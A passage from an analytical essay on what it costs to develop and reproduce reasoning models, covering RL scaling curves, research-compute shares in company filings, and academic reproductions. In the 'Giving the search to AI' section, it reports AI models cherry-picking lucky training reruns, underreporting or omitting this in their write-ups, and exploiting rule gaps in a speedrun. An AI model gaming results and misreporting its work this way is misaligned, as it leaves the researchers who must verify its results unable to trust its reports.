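Meta's team summarised each recipe by fitting an S-shaped curve to its results:

**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)**

R is the pass rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises around that point. A better recipe can raise the ceiling or approach the same ceiling with less compute, through a higher B or a lower C_mid.

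Turning the equation round gives the compute needed for a target score:

**C = C_mid × ((R − R₀) ÷ (A − R))^(1/B)**

For the finished recipe, Khatri and colleagues report A = 0.61, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. They do not list R₀, so suppose it is 0.3. A pass rate of 0.55 then requires

2,542 × (0.25 ÷ 0.06)^(1/1.92) ≈ 5,300 GPU-hours

With a starting rate of 0.2 the answer would be about 6,400 hours, and with 0.4 about 4,100.

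Without the precision fix, Meta's starting recipe has a ceiling of 0.52. The target of 0.55 lies above that ceiling, so A − R is negative and the equation has no solution. On this curve, no amount of compute makes up for the missing fix. Targets below a low ceiling also take more compute to reach, as the table shows. The table keeps B and C_mid the same in both columns to isolate the effect of the ceiling.

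| Target pass rate | GPU-hours with a ceiling of 0.61 | GPU-hours with a ceiling of 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2,500 | 3,800 |
| 0.50 | 3,500 | 8,400 |
| 0.55 | 5,300 | out of reach |
| 0.60 | 14,900 | out of reach |

This is a very clear example of knowledge that money cannot replace, but it depends on how reliable the curve is. The team estimated the two ceilings from fairly short runs. Its starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 hours, or about 6,000 with the fix. Nobody trained the unfixed version long enough to confirm that it levels off at 0.52.

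The same study also contains evidence against giving any single choice so much credit. The team reversed seven choices in the finished recipe one at a time, including the precision fix and the loss function, and each time the ceiling stayed within the margin of error. The team had estimated that margin, about 0.02, by running the identical recipe three times. The reversals mostly affected efficiency. Going back from CISPO to DAPO lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77, which means about 16% more compute to reach 90% of the total gain if the midpoint stays the same.

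The likely explanation is that several of the choices protect against the same problems. Rounding errors, for example, do a lot of damage with GRPO-style loss functions but much less with CISPO. A developer who has made most of the good choices can therefore miss one and lose only some efficiency, while one who starts with a basic recipe and misses several may be stuck at a lower score. This makes individual secrets less valuable than the jump from 0.52 to 0.61 suggests, because a follower needs a sound combination of choices and more than one will work.

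That protection may not carry over to other models. When Khatri and colleagues removed the precision fix from a run on Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model, performance fell, so they recommend keeping choices that look redundant in a small model.

### Why small trials mislead

A developer would like to test every idea cheaply and scale up only the best. The trouble is that some of the best choices look bad at first. The Meta team's fitted values for four of its runs show why:

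| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Allowing longer answers raises the pass-rate ceiling but more than quadruples the compute needed to get halfway to it. If both versions start at a pass rate of 0.3, the curves give 0.52 for the standard version after 4,000 hours and only 0.34 for the longer-answer version. A team that relied on trials of that length would reject the better setting. The longer-answer version takes the lead only after about 35,000 hours, or between roughly 28,000 and 40,000 hours for starting rates between 0.2 and 0.4. Larger batches follow the same pattern.

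Short trials also miss late failures. Meta's starting recipe appeared to work until about 3,500 hours, when too many answers began to hit the length limit.

Curve fitting helps because it lets a team estimate a recipe's ceiling before the run reaches it. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours of their largest run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. But a forecast that needs the first half of a run takes a lot of compute. They also used the first half of their 16,000-hour runs to predict the rest, and for Scout they extrapolated from 16,000 hours to 45,000, slightly less than threefold. Nobody has shown that a few hundred hours of training can predict the results of a 100,000-hour run.

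The forecast also depends on the type of curve. When the team fitted a power law, the usual choice for pre-training, to the same 50,000 hours of data, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. When they left out more of the early data, the predicted ceiling fell to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave a ceiling of 0.645 in both cases, close to where the run levelled off.

Developing know-how therefore also depends on computing power. A lab that can run only 4,000-hour trials will tend to choose methods that learn quickly but stop improving early, and its researchers may not discover this until they have more chips. The last row of the table shows another way compute matters. Switching to the larger model, Scout, raised the ceiling by 0.10, slightly more than the precision fix did in the starting recipe. Scout also overtook the smaller model's final performance with a sixth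 of the reinforcement learning compute. A better base model can make up for some weaknesses in the recipe, although somebody has to pay for its pre-training.

### Is the search getting cheaper?

Research in 2026 has turned some of the guesswork into rules. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H200 chips to study how a developer should divide a fixed number of attempts:

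**total attempts = questions per update × attempts per question × number of updates**

The experiments used between 8 and 2,048 attempts per question. With a small budget, few attempts per question and many updates work best. As the budget grows, the best number of attempts rises along a predictable curve and then levels off. In these experiments, more than 512 attempts brought no further gain. On easy questions, the additional attempts mainly make the model more reliable, and on hard ones they help it find a rare correct solution to learn from. The number of questions per update matters much less within a moderate range.

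This seems to conflict with Meta's finding that the number of attempts per question hardly matters, but Meta tested only 8 to 32 attempts and kept the total number of attempts per update constant. Khatri and colleagues themselves suggested that differences might appear with larger batches.

The curve has a similar shape for different models, but the level at which it flattens depends on the base model, the number of questions and their difficulty. Some settings also help on easy questions but hurt on hard ones. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model and a bonus for keeping the output varied. Cheng and colleagues got their best results with both on easy questions, which a base model already answered correctly in 30% to 60% of its attempts. On questions it answered correctly in at most about 6% of attempts, the penalty and bonus made training unstable, and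 removing them raised scores. A follower who copies the settings without checking how hard the questions are for its own model could easily get worse results.

An S-shaped curve that fits well over a short range of compute is also weak evidence that performance has a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a simplified theoretical case with a single training question, in which the model no longer improves at carrying out each strategy and only learns to choose the right one more often. Over a limited range of compute, its progress closely fits both an S-shaped curve, which has a ceiling, and a straight line, which does not. The same problem affects any comparison of Meta's curves with the straight lines that Ord drew through OpenAI's results.

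*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) uses small experiments to predict the performance of larger ones, their best settings, and the right model size and amount of data, and checks each type of prediction against larger runs. But it argues that such laws do not exist for every kind of task. A developer who has worked out a recipe for competition mathematics may therefore have to redo many of the experiments for another task, such as software engineering.

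Finding a recipe for mathematics with a familiar base model is clearly cheaper now than when DeepSeek began, because good default settings are public and a few measurements can replace some of the trial and error. Developers save less when they move into a field where nobody has published a recipe.

### Giving the search to AI

Developers might also reduce the cost of the search by having AI models do it. This already saves time on engineering tasks where the goal is fixed and progress is easy to measure. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot on one such task, in which METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, gave people eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People working with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as users of the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

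*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Each received a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, for experiments, but no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the training and decide what to try next.

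Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training, and when Epoch AI compared results at similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Most of that gain seems to have come from older techniques that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated almost identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only briefly in its final write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. A human researcher has to check all the results before building on them, so the models saved some labour in the search by running experiments but created more in verification.

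By the time Epoch AI finished the write-up, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. This made it possible to test whether a model can make SDPO work when the method is already in its training data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. In a separate trial, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

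The experiment is a limited measure of how hard discovery is. It covers one invention and a few models, and Epoch AI chose the invention after it had succeeded. Many human teams might also have failed to beat the same baseline, and their attempts would not have become famous papers. Each model also had only 3,000 GPU-hours, less than any one of Meta's short trials used, although the two projects used different models and chips.

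AI models did better on a task that required much less compute. The LessWrong forum post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a challenge to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. Fable added a new idea to the best existing solution, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule of an older one. Fable also exploited gaps in the rules. Training took so little compute that the tester could measure each solution by running it 200 times. Current models may find ideas more easily when each one takes little compute to test. If so, AI may reduce the cost of searching for ideas without removing the need for compute to run experiments.

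The trials in which the models already knew about SDPO are the most informative for a lab trying to reproduce others' work. The models had the central idea, and at least one had the full paper. They still had to choose settings, find errors and decide whether a bad result was due to the method or to their implementation of it, and Fable 5.1 abandoned the method even though it works.

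## What companies spend on experiments compared with final runs

Meta's team used three or four GPU-hours on search and testing for every GPU-hour of its largest run, but that ratio comes from one study of one stage of training. Company accounts give a broader view. MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computing in the prospectuses for their January 2026 listings on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the cost of the final training runs for the companies' released models, and added an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

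### From accounts to shares

The research totals come straight from the prospectuses, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They started from the number of FLOP behind each model and converted it into dollars:

**cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour**

The part in brackets is the number of operations one chip completes in an hour. An H800's peak is 989 trillion operations per second, or 1,513 trillion if the developer trained with less precise 8-bit numbers, as MiniMax did for one model. The assumed utilisation for pre-training is between 15% and 35%.

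DeepSeek-V3 is not part of the sample, so it can serve as a test. DeepSeek trained it with 8-bit numbers, using about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the middle value of each range (23% utilisation and $2.12 an hour), the formula gives $5.1 million, compared with the $5.3 million DeepSeek reported. The match is so close partly because 23% is also the utilisation Epoch AI had calculated for DeepSeek, but it shows that the assumption is realistic for at least one Chinese developer.

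Companies pay for a model some months before they release it. Denain and Wu therefore matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in calendar 2025, and also shifted Z.ai's figures by one quarter. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges. In each repetition they applied one utilisation rate and one price to all the models, because they assumed that both depend mainly on market conditions. An error in either therefore affects every model in the same direction and does not average out.

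The last column of the table is the share spent on experiments divided by the share spent on final runs.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Final runs | Experiment compute | Experiments per $1 of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million | $3.40 |
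| Z.ai | Jul 2024 – Jun 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million | $7.10 |

### How firm the shares are

MiniMax's share is the least certain, because over 40% of its estimated training cost comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that the model cost $18 million to train, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. They consider $18 million reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Across that interval, final runs would account for about 16% to 48% of MiniMax's research compute.

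Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, or $7.20 of experiments for every dollar of final run, which is close to Z.ai's ratio. This overstates spending on non-video experiments, because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on video research. If video took a third of the research budget, in line with its share of revenue, the share for everything else would be about 18%, or $4.50 of experiments for every dollar of final run.

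The assumed price of chips also matters, because it affects the estimated cost of the final runs but not the research totals, which are actual payments. If MiniMax paid $3 an hour instead of $2.12, the final runs' share of its research compute spending would rise from 22.6% to about 32%. If its chips also ran at only 15% utilisation, the share would reach 49%. So the finding that final runs take less than half of research compute holds under quite unfavorable assumptions, although adding a very expensive video model to these would overturn it for MiniMax.

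Z.ai's figure, by contrast, overstates the share of research compute spending that went to final runs. The reported total covers only fees paid to outside suppliers and leaves out the equipment that Z.ai owns.

Denain and Wu also give two different ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning: 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. R1-Zero's utilisation, about 2.4% on the same measure, is only within the appendix range. Their formula gives a cost of about $54,000 for R1-Zero's training with the middle of the main-text range, and $170,000 with the middle of the appendix range, which is much closer to the $202,000 that DeepSeek reported.

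This probably makes little difference for 2025. MiniMax's reinforcement learning run for M1 cost $530,000, less than 2% of its estimated spending on final runs. It would matter much more for a model like Grok 4 if reinforcement learning and pre-training used equal amounts of compute. The whole final run would then cost 3.3 times as much as pre-training alone at the middle of the main text's range, and 8.2 times as much at the middle of the appendix's range. Final runs could then take a much larger share of research compute than they did in these accounts.

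### Does the recipe cost more than the run?

Only part of the $9.40 that OpenAI spent on experiments for each dollar of final runs went to finding a recipe for reasoning. Experiment compute also covers work other than the search for recipes, and companies look for recipes for more than reasoning. OpenAI's 2024 spending, for example, also paid for work on pre-training, including the model GPT-4.5. The accounts don't show how much of any company's experiment compute went to reasoning.

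Generating synthetic data also counts as experiment compute. A follower that has read the leader's paper knows what kind of data to make, but it still has to pay to generate that data unless the leader has published it. This spending therefore belongs with the final run, as a cost of carrying out the method.

Later models can reuse the results of some experiments. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, report that a DeepSeek team took several months to develop multi-head latent attention. A model using this technique needs about 93% less memory to keep track of a long text. DeepSeek first released it in V2 in May 2024, then used it again in V3 and therefore in R1. Any rule for dividing its development cost among the three models would be arbitrary.

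Growth makes the problem worse because a company with a fast-rising budget is doing experiments for final runs larger than the ones it has just finished. If OpenAI's experiments in 2024 were preparing for runs twice as expensive as that year's, the proper ratio would be $4.70 of experiments per dollar of final runs, not $9.40. The one-quarter shift corrects for some of this, but research can precede a product by much more than three months.

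Experiments also use chips less efficiently. Researchers wait between runs, jobs fail, and debugging leaves machines idle, whereas engineers try to keep every chip busy during a final run. If experiments ran at half the utilisation of final runs, the $9.40 OpenAI spent on experiments for every dollar on final runs would have bought only 4.7 times as much computation. The spending ratio shouldn't be read as a ratio of computation, but it is still the right measure of cost because the company pays for idle chips too.

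Even with all these deductions, developers evidently spend a lot on finding out what works. How much of that a follower saves depends on how many of the experiments it has to repeat:

**follower's bill ÷ leader's bill = share for final runs + share for experiments × fraction repeated**

By OpenAI's figures, a follower that needed no experiments would pay 9.6% of the original cost. Repeating a tenth of the experiments would raise that to 19%, and repeating half would raise it to 55%. Large savings therefore require skipping nearly all the experiments. Ai2 had to search for Olmo 3's settings again on each base model, which suggests that a follower can't skip every experiment. No public data show whether the fraction it must repeat is closer to a tenth or a half.

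### Do followers experiment less?

Denain and Wu predict that companies further from the frontier will use a larger share of their research compute for final runs. If these companies do save on experiments, this pattern should appear in their accounts.

MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, which fits the prediction. It may have had help, since Anthropic has accused it of large-scale training on Claude's outputs. Z.ai's share is barely higher than OpenAI's, and counting its unreported equipment would narrow the gap further.

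The absolute amounts show the same split. MiniMax spent about 1/15 as much as OpenAI on final runs and 1/41 as much on experiments, so the gap was much wider for experiments. Z.ai spent 1/18 as much as OpenAI on final runs and 1/24 as much on experiments. If knowledge from the leaders had replaced most of Z.ai's own research, its gap with OpenAI should have been far wider for experiments than for final runs.

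But the share spent on final runs is a poor measure of copying, because efficient training lowers it. If a follower halved the cost of its final runs with the same research budget, its ratio of research spending to final-run spending would double, even if it took the method from someone else's paper. A company with few chips also has good reason to spend more on finding cheaper methods. Z.ai's low share could mean that it learned little from the leaders or that it learned to train cheaply.

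The comparison is also uneven because OpenAI's estimate covers an earlier period and the three companies sell different mixes of products. Only MiniMax's result supports the prediction, and much of that result depends on the cost of a video model.

### DeepSeek's whole budget

DeepSeek has published the cost of its final runs but not its research spending, so outsiders have tried to estimate the total from its chips. Patel and colleagues believed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. They estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. They were confident that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware to date.

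These numbers soon circulated as a correction to the $6 million figure. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek* gave the same firm's estimate as $1.3 billion instead of $1.6 billion. Synthesis AI's *Large Reasoning Models* repeated the original totals and rightly pointed out that the final run followed months or years of experiments by more than a hundred researchers. Neither source adds independent evidence about the size of the budget.

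The two figures also measure different things. DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3 is what it would have cost to rent 2,048 chips for about two months. The $1.6 billion is the purchase price of a much larger stock of machines that will work for years. DeepSeek shares these machines with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created and finances it, and they are used for trading and serving customers as well as for research. Both figures could be correct, but neither is the cost of developing R1.

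If all 50,000 chips had been available for a full year, they would have supplied roughly 438 million GPU-hours, of which V3 and R1 together used 2.9 million, or 0.7%. Even the 10,000 H800s that Patel and colleagues included in their count would have supplied 88 million, of which the two models used just over 3%. Both shares are far below OpenAI's 9.6%. DeepSeek may have used a larger share of its computing for experiments than OpenAI did, but it also trained other models, and many of the chips must have been in use for other work or not yet installed.

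Figures that DeepSeek published later cast some doubt on what SemiAnalysis inferred about R1. Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek had left the compute out of its first R1 paper because the number would have revealed how many chips it had. They also thought that generating the training data had taken considerable compute. DeepSeek reported using 512 chips for the reinforcement learning and only 5,000 GPU-hours to create the fine-tuning data, which supports neither argument. SemiAnalysis based its estimate of the chip stock on other evidence, so that estimate could still be about right.

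The other companies' shares give another way to estimate DeepSeek's research costs. The final runs for V3 and R1 cost $5.9 million in total. If that was between 9.6% and 22.6% of spending on the research compute behind them, the total was between $26 million and $61 million, including $20 million to $55 million for experiments. This assumes that DeepSeek resembled the other three companies, which nobody outside it can check. The estimate is still a better guide to what a follower might save than the price of all DeepSeek's servers.

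### What the 2026 filings add

Denain and Wu hoped that share sales by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide better data. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator on 26 October 2026 and updated it a week later with third-quarter results.

Anthropic's filing lists $8.95 billion in "compute and infrastructure" expenses for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, puts the expense at another $9.86 billion for the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to $18.8 billion.

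This total includes the cost of running models for customers as well as developing them, so it is only an upper limit on research compute. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's final runs in those nine months cost $1 billion. They would be 21% of research compute if research took a quarter of the $18.8 billion, and 7% if it took three quarters. That range comes entirely from not knowing the split, and it is wider than the gap between OpenAI and MiniMax.

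The cost of Anthropic's final runs would also be harder to estimate than the cost of the Chinese companies' runs, because Anthropic keeps the size of its models secret. MiniMax and Z.ai have published most of their models, so outsiders can work out roughly how much computation went into training them.

Differences in compute prices are another obstacle. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives compute costs of $5.6 billion for the second quarter, so they rose by about 76% in the third, while revenue rose by 47%. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5 billion of computing obtained at short notice, along with a large charge for matching donations. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that such computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year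 contracts. More than half of the third-quarter compute bill was therefore at the higher price. The same experiment could cost quite different amounts depending on which contract supplied the chips, and a single assumed price per GPU-hour would hide this difference.

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's costs were $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. These headline figures don't isolate research compute either, so the prospectuses of two much smaller Chinese companies remain the best evidence from filings on how developers divide their research spending.

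### Staff

Research compute figures do not include the salaries of the people who decide which experiments to run. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had about 150 employees in early 2025. If each earned the $100,000 to $200,000 a year that Epoch AI gives for junior researchers there, the annual payroll would have been $15 million to $30 million, or roughly three to five times the cost of the final runs for V3 and R1.

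The true figure is probably higher. Patel and colleagues relay a claim that DeepSeek offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. If ten of the 150 earned that much, they would add about $11 million. Either way, a year of salaries probably cost about as much as the experiment compute implied by the other companies' shares, and both cost much more than the final runs.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.80 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar it spent on staff, based on the $3.15 billion in personnel expenses that Franzen lists. The comparison with DeepSeek is loose, because Anthropic's computing costs include serving customers and its payroll includes employees who don't work on research. Still, Anthropic's personnel expenses for those six months were about a hundred times the high estimate of DeepSeek's basic payroll for a full year.

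A follower may not need to hire researchers from the leading American companies. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek recruited only in China, often from leading universities, and valued ability and curiosity more than credentials. Its job advertisements promised access to tens of thousands of chips without usage limits.

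## What independent reproductions achieved and what they cost

The attempts to copy o1 and R1 offer more direct evidence than company accounts, which can't show how many experiments a follower has to repeat. Most of the teams were small academic groups that described their methods and sometimes their costs. Early teams had little more than OpenAI's announcement to work from, while later teams had DeepSeek's paper and weights.

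### Guessing at o1

A lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described its attempt to reproduce o1 in a series of papers called "O1 Replication Journey". In the first, published about a month after o1, the team guessed that a model could learn to reason from records of a whole search, including the wrong turns. A program explored a tree of partial solutions, and the team selected paths that contained mistakes but ended in the right answer. A language model then explained each mistake, and the team fine-tuned its own model on the resulting text.

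Other groups also built their attempts around search. Synthesis AI describes o1-Coder, a programming model that combined Monte Carlo tree search with a process reward model. OpenAI's well-known published work on process reward models had suggested this approach. DeepSeek had tried both techniques and dropped them, but outsiders did not learn this until January 2025.

By November the Shanghai lab had found a shortcut, which was to train on solutions from OpenAI's own reasoning models. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-72B on tens of thousands of these solutions. OpenAI showed users only a summary of each chain of thought. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of ways to reproduce o1, the team therefore asked o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, to expand its summaries. The new model solved 13 of the 30 problems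 on the 2024 AIME, one more than o1-preview but well short of o1-mini's 21.

The lab also fine-tuned a general-purpose Qwen model on about 5,000 of these solutions and their Chinese translations. The model's score on one test of factual knowledge fell from 69% to 63%. Huang and colleagues attributed much of its trouble with facts to its longer reasoning, which included fake search-engine queries with invented results.

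The same paper rates the openness of seven attempts to reproduce o1 on a 100-point scale. The lab that wrote it gave its own two papers 76 and 79. DeepSeek, the most successful follower, was among the least informative at that point. Its preview of R1 scored 20, with no points for data or method.

*Sky-T1*, published by the Berkeley group NovaSky in January 2025, shortly before the full R1, claimed that readers could train their own o1-preview model for under $450. The group fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 16,000 problems with reasoning generated by QwQ, Alibaba's reasoning model. This took 19 hours on eight H100s, or 152 GPU-hours, and raised the score on MATH-500 from 76.2% to 82.4%. The $450 covers only training a model to imitate one that Alibaba had already built, and excludes the cost of generating the examples.

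### With the recipe in hand

Days after DeepSeek released R1, a Berkeley team led by the doctoral student Jiayi Pan announced TinyZero. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*, the team took a base model with 3 billion parameters and trained it by reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to search for solutions and check its own work. It did so without copying a stronger model, so TinyZero reproduced DeepSeek's method, but only for one simple game.

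For DeepScaleR, a more ambitious project also from Berkeley, the team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 mathematics problems. Training took 3,800 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips and cost $4,500. The project's code page, Luo's *DeepScaleR* (2025), reports that the model scored 43.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 40.0% for o1-preview.

That price depended heavily on DeepSeek's earlier work. *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview* (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning on a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs. Epoch AI lists that starting model's AIME score as 28.9%. The reinforcement learning therefore added about 14 points, and the final score was only a little more than half of R1's 79.8%.

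Other projects of early 2025 also split between distillation and reinforcement learning. s1, another low-cost model, was distilled by fine-tuning a Qwen model on 1,000 examples of reasoning from a Google model. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO reproduced the recipe by applying reinforcement learning directly to Qwen base models. Hugging Face's Open-R1 set out to do both, starting with distillation from R1.

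The table compares the attempts with the clearest figures, and adds Olmo 3, Ai2's fully open model.

| Project | Starting model | Used a stronger model's outputs? | Stated cost | Result | What the cost leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 Replication Journey, second paper | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Yes, OpenAI's | None | AIME 2024: 13 of 30 | – |
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Yes, QwQ's | $450 | MATH-500: 76.2% → 82.4% | Generating the examples; training QwQ and Qwen |
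| TinyZero | 3-billion-parameter base model | No | $30 | Learned one number game | Training the base model |
| DeepScaleR | Qwen 1.5B, already distilled from R1 | Yes, in the starting model | $4,500 | AIME 2024: 28.9% → 43.1% | R1, the distillation and Qwen's pre-training |
| Olmo 3 | None (Ai2 trained its own base model) | Yes | $2.75 million | Ahead of open models of its size on several benchmarks | Most of the work of finding the recipe |

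None of the cheap projects paid for a base model, and only TinyZero did without a stronger model's reasoning.

Olmo 3 comes closest to a complete reproduction, because Ai2 trained the whole model and published the data and code along with the weights. Epoch AI notes that it outperformed the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Its training included distillation, so this gain isn't due entirely to better training methods.

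All of these models were well short of the frontier. The target for Sky-T1 and DeepScaleR was o1-preview, which scored about half as high as the full o1 on the 2024 AIME and less than half as high as o3. Olmo 3 succeeded against models of its own size, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the frontier has advanced since then.

### What publication changed

The clearest change after R1 was in method, as outsiders who had been building tree searches and step-by-step scorers could now start with a simple loop that rewarded correct final answers. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that attempts to reproduce o1 had been moving strongly away from explicit search, and that rumours had already suggested o1 might have skipped fine-tuning before its reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's paper showed that skipping this step worked.

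It also showed how long to keep training. According to Lambert, Ai2 had normally run this kind of reinforcement learning for hundreds of updates, and for only about 50 on its largest models. R1-Zero's training ran for thousands. A developer who stopped after 50 updates could easily have concluded that the method did little.

The effect on cost is harder to isolate, because DeepSeek released the method and the weights together. Lambert expected most researchers to skip the R1-Zero stage and take their first training examples from R1 itself. A team that did this and repeated the remaining stages at full size could avoid more than two thirds of what DeepSeek spent on reasoning training. That saving depends on having the finished model, since a team with only the paper would still need to produce the examples.

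The first paper on R1 did not contain the whole recipe. Luo and colleagues complained that the exact recipe, settings and systems behind R1 were still unavailable, and described high computing cost as one of the biggest obstacles to scaling up reinforcement learning. Small teams got around both problems by using small models and narrow tasks. Their budgets are good evidence that the basic idea is cheap to try, but little evidence of what matching R1 would cost, because none of them matched it.

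The time saved is uncertain for the same reason. DeepSeek took 130 days from o1's announcement to release a model that matched o1 in mathematics. TinyZero took days, but its task was much easier.

### Does the training add anything new?

Sceptics object that reinforcement learning may only have made the base models more reliable at problems they could already solve. If so, the reproductions were cheap because someone else had paid for the ability during pre-training.

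Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

A simple example with two problems shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256:

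| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it has lost the ability to solve B.

Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, trained models did better than base models with one attempt, but base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. The DAPO model also began with a large lead on AIME but lost it as the number of attempts grew.

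A base model might guess the right answer if it has hundreds of attempts, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model had valid solutions for 23 of its 25. Guessing therefore explains little of the result on GSM8K, but the check on AIME covered only a handful of problems.

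The same crossover appears in a newer model, Qwen3-14B. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

But other experiments have found real gains from reinforcement learning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied what the model saw in pre-training under controlled conditions. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 when pre-training had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Pre-training does heavily cover the tasks in ordinary mathematics and coding benchmarks, which may be why Yue and colleagues found no such gains.

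Reinforcement learning can also expand the set of problems a model can solve when tasks have several dependent steps. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that could look up documents. When one search depended on the result of another, reinforcement learning increased the number of solvable problems by a net four, while fine-tuning on expert examples reduced it by four. Reinforcement learning made no difference on pure mathematics. These are small numbers from one model. The paper also attributes the gain to strategies that the base model already used occasionally.

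A little guidance from a teacher can further extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes finding problems just beyond the model's reach and adding guidance on a few of them, so that some attempts succeed and reinforcement learning can reinforce the new approach. This improved pass@256 more consistently than plain reinforcement learning did.

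The objection is largely right about the cheap reproductions, which trained existing models on familiar kinds of mathematics. But the recipe could still be valuable, because a model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is no use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is right. Base models with this hidden ability were already public in autumn 2024, yet the Shanghai lab found it easier to copy o1-mini's answers than to draw the ability out.

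### Rewards that carry no information

Experiments in 2025 raised a more awkward problem for cheap reproductions. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct rewards with worse and worse ones. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
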